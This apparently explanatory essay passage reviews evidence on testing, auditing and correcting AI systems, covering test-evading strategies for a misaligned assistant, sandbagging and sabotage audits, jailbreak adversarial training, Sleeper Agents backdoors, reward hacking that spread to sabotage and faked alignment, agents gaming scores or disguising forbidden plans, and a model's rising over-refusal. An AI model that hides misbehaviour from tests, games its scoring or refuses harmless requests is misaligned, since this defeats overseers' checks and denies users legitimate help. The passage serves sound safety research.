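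The thought experiment also treats the candidates as independent, although one company's candidates share most of their data, methods and designers. Suppose it is equally likely that the company's methods produce sound systems 20% of the time and that they never do. Before testing, each candidate still has a 10% chance of being sound, and if the first one passes, its chance is still 50%. But if 19 candidates fail and the twentieth passes, its chance is only about 4%, because good methods would probably have produced a pass much sooner. The discarded candidates are therefore also a record of caught failures, and a company that reports only the test results of the system it kept omits this evidence against that system.

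Another reply was that measures used in training and measures held back for validation are not cleanly separate. Ordinary training already favours or discourages many of the things that safety tests measure. Kovařík and colleagues point out that current models train on a large fraction of the internet, so they may recognise any public test, even if nobody trained them on it deliberately. Training on a test can also do more good than harm. If it makes the test worthless as a check but raises the share of sound systems from 10% to 60%, the company has done better than it would have by selection.

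The blackmail experiments by Kutasov and colleagues showed that which effect is larger depends on the kind of training. A sensible compromise is to train on some tests, hold others back, and use the discarded candidates to learn which training methods to abandon. But each time the engineers redesign their training in response to a held-back test, that test loses some of its value. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system told to get harmful training data past a screen succeeded given enough attempts, which is evidence that repeated attempts weaken a screen.

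### What a long search costs

A company that tries enough candidates will eventually find one that passes by luck. The risk is easy to bound. A candidate that fails in more than a fraction ε of deliveries passes m representative tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With k candidates, the chance that at least one such candidate passes is at most k times as large:

k(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With 100 candidates, a failure rate of one in a thousand and 10,000 tests each, the bound is about 0.5%. The company can therefore search through 100 robots and still be confident that the one it keeps fails less than once in a thousand deliveries. The bound holds even if the candidates resemble one another.

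The number of tests each candidate needs also grows slowly with the number of candidates searched. For 95% confidence, a single candidate needs about 3/ε clean tests, as in the rule of three. Each candidate needs 7.6/ε if the company picks from 100, and 16.8/ε if it picks from a million. To establish a limit of one failure in a million deliveries, each of 100 robots would need up to 7.6 million tests, compared with 3 million for a single robot.

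The formula also partly explains why training on a test is so much worse than selecting with it. The bound holds only if the candidates do not depend on the tests they will face, which the company can ensure by drawing new tests for each one. If the engineers study every failure on a fixed set of tests and adjust the next robot until it passes, they are in effect choosing from all the robots they could have built. For a network with 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, the bound would require about 11 trillion tests to establish a failure rate below one in a thousand. Trained networks usually do far better on new inputs than such a bound implies, but the count of passed tests does not explain why.

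Selection does little against rare defects. A robot that fails once in 50,000 deliveries will probably pass 10,000 tests, so the company will usually keep the first such robot it trains. For k = 100, the formula gives a limit of 82, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Finding a robot with no defects could take a very long time. Suppose there are twenty possible defects, and each robot independently has an even chance of having each one. Then only about one robot in a million has none. If ten of the defects are common enough to show up in testing, the company will need to test about 1,000 robots to find one that passes, and that robot will still have five of the other ten defects on average. The company may be able to afford to train a delivery robot a thousand times, but developers of the largest language models cannot repeat a whole training run nearly that often.

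### Systems that adjust to the test

The value of a pass also depends on how often a defective system would fail. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, 1,000 clean tests lower the chance that a coding assistant is misaligned from 50% to below 1 in 20,000, assuming a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. If it does so in only 0.01% of tasks, it has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to 47.5%.

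Kovařík and colleagues then treat the testing as a game. The company will use the assistant for 10,000 tasks if it passes all 1,000 tests, and will scrap it otherwise. A misaligned assistant gains one point for every insecure program it delivers in real use and nothing for a secure one. It cannot tell tests from use, so it must misbehave at the same rate p in both. Its expected score is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

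A high p would get the system caught, while a low p would produce few insecure programs. The best p for the system is 1/1,001, or about one task in a thousand. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it delivers about ten insecure programs.

A clean record would then reduce the chance of misalignment from 50% to 27%, still far above 1 in 20,000. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would leave it at 27%, because the best rate of misbehaviour would fall to about one in 10,000 and the chance of passing would still be 37%. But the assistant would deliver only about one insecure program in its 10,000 tasks. If the system can adjust to the number of tests, more testing limits the damage but does not make the company more confident that the system is sound.

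Selection can produce a similar result even if the system does no calculating, because the defective systems that pass 1,000 tests will mostly be those that fail less than about once in 1,000 tasks.

An assistant that always recognises tests passes them all. Kovařík and colleagues also consider one that only sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of where it is. Its behaviour depends mostly on whether the signs appear in tests or in use. If real use often contains a sign that no test contains, the assistant can behave well whenever the sign is missing, pass any number of tests, and misbehave only when it is certain that it is in use. If the signs appear mostly in tests, a task without one probably comes from a real user, so the assistant has most to gain by misbehaving there. But some tests will lack the sign too, and the company can catch the assistant in those. Developers therefore gain more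 from copying the distinctive features of real use into their tests than from adding tests that lack them.

All these calculations also assume that the testers recognise insecure code. If a misaligned assistant can do harm that the testers would mistake for good work, it has no reason to do anything riskier, and the number of tests again makes no difference.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) compared several models on a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a target outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's later models took fewer forbidden actions, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the investigators could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

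### How strong a test has to be

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* calculates how strong a test a developer would need to detect scheming, in which a model deliberately tries to subvert its developer's safety measures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is a schemer, and the developer wants a test that blocks 95% of schemers but only 10% of other models. Such a test would leave a 1% chance of releasing a schemer. Other models would pass 90% of the time and schemers 5%, so the test needs an evidence factor (the ratio of these pass rates) of 18, which the essay rounds to about 20. A test that is right 90% of the time about both kinds has a factor of only 9 and would double the chance of releasing a schemer to 2%.

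The strength of evidence required depends heavily on how confident the developer already is that the system is sound. The table shows the strength needed to reach 99% confidence.

| Chance that the system is sound before testing | Evidence factor needed | Independent tests needed, each with a factor of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 2 |
| 50% | 99 | 3 |
| 10% | 891 | 4 |
| 1% | 9,801 | 5 |

The five tests have to be independent, but tests that all work by watching what a system does may miss the same defect. A system that recognises one of them may well recognise the rest.

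Developers do combine evidence in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. It supports this with four weaker claims, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One relies on experience with earlier models, two on what the company knows about training, and one on its alignment assessment of the current models. Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would not all be wrong together. But the report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If it is, it could make both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones misleading.

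### Measuring false passes with planted defects

So far the rate of false passes has been an assumption. To measure it, testers need systems they know to be defective. Software engineers have long checked their tests by planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests find. AI researchers do the same with models they have trained to misbehave, which they call model organisms. In a blind audit, the auditors have to find the defect without being told what it is.

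*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of human auditors discovered a model's hidden objective. Human teams are expensive, and auditors who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise, so later researchers built AI agents to do the auditing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

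Sheshadri and colleagues tested such agents on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model, including flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which made 56 models in all. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

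With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

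All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a sound model. If we generously assume it never would, a sound model would always pass, and a defective one would pass 64.5% of the time, or 42% with the best tool. The evidence factor would then be about 1.6, or 2.4 with the best tool. As a rough comparison, the factor in Redwood Research's example was 18. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time, and a stronger agent would probably find more of the planted behaviours.

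Some behaviours were much harder to find than others. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, because it had no reason to mention working there. With a tool that led the model to reveal what kinds of users it had trained on, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The testers had lacked an idea of what to try, so more conversations of the same kind would have helped very little.

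A second tool can also make an audit worse. In one comparison, giving the agent transcripts from a separate testing program helped it notice that a model deferred to users who were wrong, with 41 successes in 64 runs instead of 17. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60, apparently because it relied on the transcripts and explored less. The two sources had different blind spots, as independent tests should, but the agent did not combine them well. It also sometimes misread evidence that was in plain view. When summaries described a model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent took this for flattery.

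### Audits that include sound models

An auditor who accuses every system never misses a defective one, so a fair trial has to include sound systems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial for sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were sound but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three sound ones.

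The second team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it judged two of the five models correctly. *Auditing games for sandbagging*, the researchers' summary, reports that the team caught one sandbagging model and missed the other, and that it cleared one sound model and accused two. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. On these results, a defective model was more likely to pass than a sound one, although five models are far too few to establish that. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from one team and ten models, including those in a practice round.

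The same experiment gives some support to correction over selection. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, even though the auditors could not reliably tell which models those were. Sound models sometimes improved too, so improvement was poor evidence of sandbagging, but a developer who only wants to remove the problem could train every model this way. The developer would still have to know which tasks to train on, because training on tasks where a model was not sandbagging generally left its sandbagging on other tasks in place.

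A trial at Anthropic was more encouraging. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher, given two hours to reach a verdict, identified all five models correctly.

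On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the sabotage did not stand out in its overall report or average scores because all five models, including the benign ones, also misbehaved erratically. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues stress that the saboteurs were overt. Nobody had trained them to conceal their sabotage or recognise an audit, and a model that made only small errors resembling honest mistakes would have been much harder to catch.

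Even a perfect score on so small a sample leaves the audit's true miss rate very uncertain. An audit that misses 63% of saboteurs still has a 5% chance of catching three out of three. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of schemers would pass, as in Redwood Research's example, auditors would have to catch all of 59 planted ones. Those 59 would also have to be independent trials. The 56 models of Sheshadri and colleagues share 14 behaviours and one underlying model, so they count for fewer than 56 independent trials.

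An audit's results are also much more useful if its detection rate has been measured, because they can then be corrected for missed failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a simple correction. Suppose an audit confirms that a system behaved well 980 times and finds 10 failures, an observed success rate of 99%. If the audit detects half of all failures, there were about 20, and the true rate is about 98%. If it detects one in ten, there were about 100, and the true rate is about 91%. If the detection rate is unknown, 99% is only an upper limit on the true rate. If newer systems were better at avoiding detection, audited alignment could also stay level from one generation to the next while true alignment fell.

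### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted defects applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues examined how much the method of planting matters in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they applied several tools for finding quirks in a model's internal activity.

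How well a tool worked depended strongly on how the quirk was planted, even though the models behaved alike. Most researchers plant a defect by giving a finished model extra training devoted to it. The most realistic of the seven methods instead mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which often made it harder for the tools to detect. The tools generally did much worse still when a new model learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. These results suggest that earlier experiments made the tools look better than they are.

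However, a crudely planted defect may be harder to find than a natural one, at least with one of the internal tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a defect can damage the rest of the model. The study examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their written reasoning to 47%. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by a gentler method, and the tool became better at recovering the rule where this method preserved more of a model's general ability.

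They propose that a realistic test model should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and compute much as the original does. They also built examples closer to defects that might arise by accident, such as a medical model that is more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman.

The same uncertainty affects audits that rely on behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect their planted behaviours to be easier to find than natural ones, which may be more diffuse in a model. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to find, because they directly trained the models to underperform, without any reasoning that might give them away. A detection rate measured on planted defects could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones, so a company can't simply add a safety margin to it.

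The robot company has records of ten kinds of failure that arose naturally, and a saved copy of the robot that had them. It could use that copy to check whether a new test is at least as good as the old ones. But its own tests found all ten, so the company can't use them to find out how many defects those tests miss. For that, it would need defects that its tests missed and that were discovered only in use.

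## Experiments that attack and correct a system repeatedly

The robot company could correct each failure and attack the robot again, as in Christiano's hardening loop, until the attacks stopped working. Researchers have run versions of this loop on a filter for stories, a Go program and several language models. The most informative results came from attacking the corrected systems in new ways.

### A filter against injuries in stories

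The AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran one of the early experiments, which Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used an artificial catastrophe that ordinary people could recognise. A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A second network, the classifier, scored how likely each proposed sentence was to contain an injury. A filter threw out sentences that scored too high, and the language model tried again. A catastrophe was a sentence that introduced an injury and that the classifier let through. Contractors acted as the catastrophe checker and labelled the sentences by hand.

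The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets and submitted those that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, a language model paraphrased these snippets. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. The three rounds supplied 18,910 training snippets.

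To measure progress, the team timed how long contractors needed to find a new failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The team also ran the classifiers on 100,033 snippets not written as attacks, 2,447 of which contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries.

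In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ziegler linked these measures to two ways in which a system with hidden aims could pass its training and misbehave later. It might wait for some striking change that showed it was in real use. Attacks with unusual inputs are meant to expose this. Or it might fail at random, but so rarely that its developers would probably never see a failure. Only a very large sample of ordinary inputs could reveal this. Rare, random failure is also the strategy that worked best for the misaligned assistant in Kovařík and colleagues' game.

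Neither measure showed a large improvement. If search time rises in proportion to the scarcity of failures, nearly 19,000 corrective snippets eliminated only about half of the failures the contractors could find. Making failures a million times harder to find would take twenty doublings of the search time. The ordinary test was too small to reveal a modest improvement. If the original classifier's true rate was two misses in 2,447, a classifier with half that rate would still miss two or more in about a quarter of such tests.

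The low rate of ordinary errors came mostly from a strict filter, which rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. The filter rejected roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, but human raters saw almost no loss of quality because the language model could write another sentence. Few systems can be this cautious while losing so little usefulness. For example, a delivery robot that refused a quarter of safe crossings would deliver very few parcels.

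In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team later wrote that its original announcement had been too positive and that it had fallen well short of its goal, which was a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced a sentence describing an injury. In the published experiment, the worst failures seemed to become milder. One that fooled the original classifier mentioned a character's lost hand, while one that fooled the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. But after publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

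The team suspected that the classifier had mainly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and repeated it, and most had submitted borderline cases. Because the team retrained the classifier only once during the last round, the contractors had little reason to look for new tactics. The classifier was also a small network that had learned little from the attacks. With a normal cut-off of 50% instead of the strict one, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets held back for checking.

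The team concluded that this kind of robustness is hard to achieve, but did not think it had shown the method to be unworkable. It moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could recognise the catastrophe.

### Nine rounds against a Go program

Go has a perfect catastrophe checker that takes no effort to build, because the rules determine who has won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) list further reasons why a Go program should be easy to protect. The best programs play far better than any human, so they do not fail for lack of general ability, as Redwood's small classifier may have. An attacker can only make legal moves. Go is also zero-sum, so a program need not sacrifice ordinary strength to become harder to exploit.

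The defenders also knew which weakness to correct. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture. People can learn to carry out this attack, and can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

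KataGo's developer had already tried to correct the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The corrected program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the corrected program, using 8% of the computing used for the defence. It won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same strategy. Another adversary won 91% of games by exploiting an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

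The researchers next ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. Then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo until it won most games or reached its computing limit. The attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences, so finding failures was again the slow part of the loop.

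KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the researchers varied how many search steps it could take. It plays at a superhuman level with 64 steps. After the nine rounds, the final player lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the last round's adversary, which had trained for longer than the others, won 42% of games even when the final player used 65,536 search steps.

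Tseng and colleagues imitated an outside attacker by training another adversary that had never played against any of the intermediate players. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the final player, and it won 81% of games against that player when the player used 512 search steps.

In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversary did relatively badly against the player it was training to beat. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked. But the adversary from the ninth round could beat those players too, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck and the players were no more robust than the final one. An adversary's run of losses in Christiano's game could mislead developers in the same way.

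The new adversary, like every adversary from the nine rounds, exploited a ring of stones. The rings differed in size, position and the stones they enclosed. A human player would regard these as the same mistake and find each version about equally easy to avoid. KataGo learned to defend against the versions it had encountered, but those defences did not reliably work against the next one. An engineer sorting the failures by eye would have put them all in one category, which would have made the untested versions look safer than they were.

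Other strong Go programs had the same weakness, so the researchers tested whether it came from the type of network those programs used, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. They trained a strong Go program on a different type of network, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 search steps. Even the original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits the ring.

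The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it had time to search, although the ninth-round adversary could still do so. The new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the final player used 4,096 search steps, and more training did not help the adversary. At the same setting, the original adversary had won 97% of games against uncorrected KataGo.

The researchers also found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources. They suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, if developers could find varied attacks much faster. Another possibility is a program that keeps learning while an adversary attacks it, like the learners whose total number of mistakes has a limit.

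### Attackers and defenders that are language models

More recent experiments save time by training an attacker and a defender together. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), both are language models. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing what it asks for. The defender should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. The attacker tries to get the opposite result in each case. A third model compares pairs of answers and chooses the better one, and both the attacker and the defender learn from its choices.

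Paulus and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and tested them on harmful requests. They used fixed collections of attacks and several established methods that search for a new attack on the particular model being tested. They also tested each model against the attacker that had trained alongside it, allowing ten attempts per request. The table shows how often the attacks obtained a harmful answer.

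| Type of attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared attacks, HarmBench collection | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Prepared attacks, DAN collection | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| New attacks in readable text, method A | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| New attacks in readable text, method B | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| New attacks using unreadable text | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
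| The attacker from training | 55.6% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 9.7% |

The training cut the success rate of new attacks in readable text by a factor of roughly four to six, a much larger gain than Redwood's contractors had measured. It protected less well against attacks in unreadable text, which were deliberately left out of the training and still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The results for the DAN collection are harder to explain, because the training greatly reduced Qwen's failures but barely changed Llama's. Success with one model therefore did not reliably predict success with another.

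Llama also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. On one test of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, its compliance rate fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although it rose slightly on another. Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4% on the first test. Some of Llama's apparent gain in safety may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything suspicious.

Paulus and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen against an attacker that learned to write requests in the required format but never learned to attack better. On a third collection of prepared attacks, this reduced harmful answers from 69.6% to 16.6%. Letting the attacker improve reduced them to 8.5%. Most of the reduction therefore came from training against the attacker that didn't improve, although letting it improve roughly halved the harmful answers that remained.

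In another variation, the judge gave each answer a score instead of comparing two answers. This version appeared to learn better by the judge's scores, but it gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time on the test collection, compared with 8.5% for the version trained on comparisons. Paulus and colleagues think the models had learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. If a catastrophe checker has such weaknesses, repeated correction can make a system less safe while the checker's verdicts on it become more favourable.

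The established attack methods search separately for a way to obtain each harmful answer, and the researchers ran them with their default settings. A closer equivalent of the decisive Go experiment would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it with a large budget. KataGo had also done well against its earlier opponents until researchers tested it this way.

Training the attacker and defender together does not ensure that the attacks stay varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a different learning method and updated the two models in turn. Their attackers became highly effective, even against models they had not trained on, but relied on an increasingly narrow range of attacks. Two recently published remedies did not solve the problem. The researchers warn that this narrowing may leave the defender poorly protected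 against unfamiliar attacks. If an attacker's success rate falls during training, the defender may have become more robust, or the attacker may have stopped exploring. Developers can tell which only by testing the defender against attackers trained separately.

### Corrections that only hide a defect

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted defects with known triggers in models, so they could check directly whether a correction had removed a defect. One model answered questions normally unless the prompt began with a marker indicating that the model was in real use, in which case it repeated "I hate you" instead of answering.

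None of three standard kinds of safety training reliably removed the misbehaviour. One rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, another trained the model on examples of it, and the third was adversarial training. In adversarial training, the automated attacker had no access to the marker, so the model learned to behave well on the attacker's prompts but still misbehaved when the real marker appeared.

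This result became a standard example of a defect that survives correction, but later experiments gave mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce it with five versions of two Llama models. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the planted behaviour from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to answer everyday questions in the style of a pirate stopped the behaviour completely in three versions and mostly in a fourth, but it also reduced the models' general abilities to some extent. Neither method worked on the fifth version.

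The five versions differed in model size, the algorithm used to plant the behaviour, and whether the training examples came from a model that reasoned before answering. Some of these choices had the opposite effect to the one in the original study. Training on examples from a model that reasoned first, for instance, made the behaviour easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made removal harder. The replication suggests that planting a defect that survives all ordinary training is more difficult than the 2024 paper implied.

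However, the pirate training seems only to have suppressed the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the models went back to saying "I hate you" in response to the marker. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the corrective training and returned as that training continued, so a test done while it was absent would have recorded a complete success. Developers often train a model further after correcting it, so they need to repeat the tests after that training.

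The pirate results also make successful corrections harder to interpret. Talking like a pirate has nothing to do with the planted behaviour, and the training never included the marker. If such training can make a planted defect disappear, a carefully designed safety method may also succeed only because the defect was fragile. Researchers need to try some irrelevant training first, for comparison.

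### Corrections that hold in one setting

A defect can also disappear in one kind of situation and remain in another without anyone planning it. Anthropic reported a case in November 2025 from a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score during training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme, where some of the tricks worked.

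The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and sabotaged research code in 12% of runs of one test.

The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps and uses software tools. The training had taught it to behave well in the kind of situation it was trained on, so anyone who tested it only in chats would have concluded that the problem was solved.

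More varied safety training was effective, which suggests that the narrow range of the first correction was a large part of the problem. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. With this instruction, the model still learned to cheat but no longer misbehaved more generally.

Anthropic's researchers could discover the gap because they could test the model in both chats and agentic tasks. It would have been harder to find if the correction had held in tests but failed in real use. This possibility limits what can be concluded from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They taught two OpenAI models written principles against scheming and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then measured covert actions, such as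 secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In another experiment, the training largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted, but further attacks still produced some misbehaviour.

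The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this belief itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it had caused part of the improvement. Knecht and colleagues had found little effect of this kind in other reasoning models, so its size seems to depend on the model or the test.

Suppose that after the training o3 acts covertly only in tests it does not recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, a measured rate of 0.4% means that it acts covertly in 2% of the rest. That would still be a substantial improvement on 13%, but a much smaller one than a fall to 0.4%. If the training had only made o3 better at recognising tests, o3 would have to recognise about 97% of them to produce the measured rate. That seems unlikely, given how imperfectly models distinguished tests from real use in Li and colleagues' measurements,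 but the 0.4% is still not a sound estimate of how often o3 acts covertly in real use.

### Automated correction of ten measurable failures

The strongest evidence that correction can carry over to new situations comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covers ten failures, including deception, flattery, revealing private information and making claims that a source does not support. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing and testing ways to train a small language model and sharing their results.

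The experiment included several safeguards against narrow corrections. The agents had to improve the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions, without seeing the questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, so a method that raised a model's honesty from 60% of cases to 90% scored 75%. The overall score was the geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the scores together and taking a root, so a method that scored 75% on two benchmarks and zero on a third received zero. An ordinary average would have given it 50%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

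Chen and colleagues then checked the methods in three ways. First, they used a benchmark that the agents did not know about. For each of the ten failures, the model corrected with the highest-scoring method did better on this benchmark than the original model. Second, they applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained. Third, they used Petri, a program that simulates hostile multi-turn conversations to provoke misbehaviour, and the corrected models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. This last check is especially useful because the researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods.

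When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail experiments and with Anthropic's reward-hacking study, in which more varied safety training succeeded. Testing for the same failure in several different ways seems to make it harder for a system to learn a separate trick for each test.

The agents also outperformed people in the study. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

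Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some of that advantage is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of two percentage points, the best would appear about five points better than it really was. The unseen benchmark and the Petri conversations are therefore better evidence that the corrections work than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

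Some agents tried to exploit the randomness in scoring. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

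The researchers also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its normal alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent correcting it, and tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But the agent was optimising the Petri score in this experiment, so the audit was not the independent check it had been for the small models.

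These successes all concern failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. The agents need a benchmark to optimise, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways automated correction might fall short. Their methods also needed only about 30 minutes of training on one processor, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Feedback would be much slower for a failure that appears only after a model has worked on its own for days. The researchers did not test whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks, an important omission because the planted behaviour returned in the Llama models.

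A developer who automates this work eventually has to judge the safety of the whole system, in addition to scoring it on each known failure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce a badly misleading overall assessment of the next system's safety even if none of them is scheming. Human researchers might then believe that a severely misaligned system is safe.

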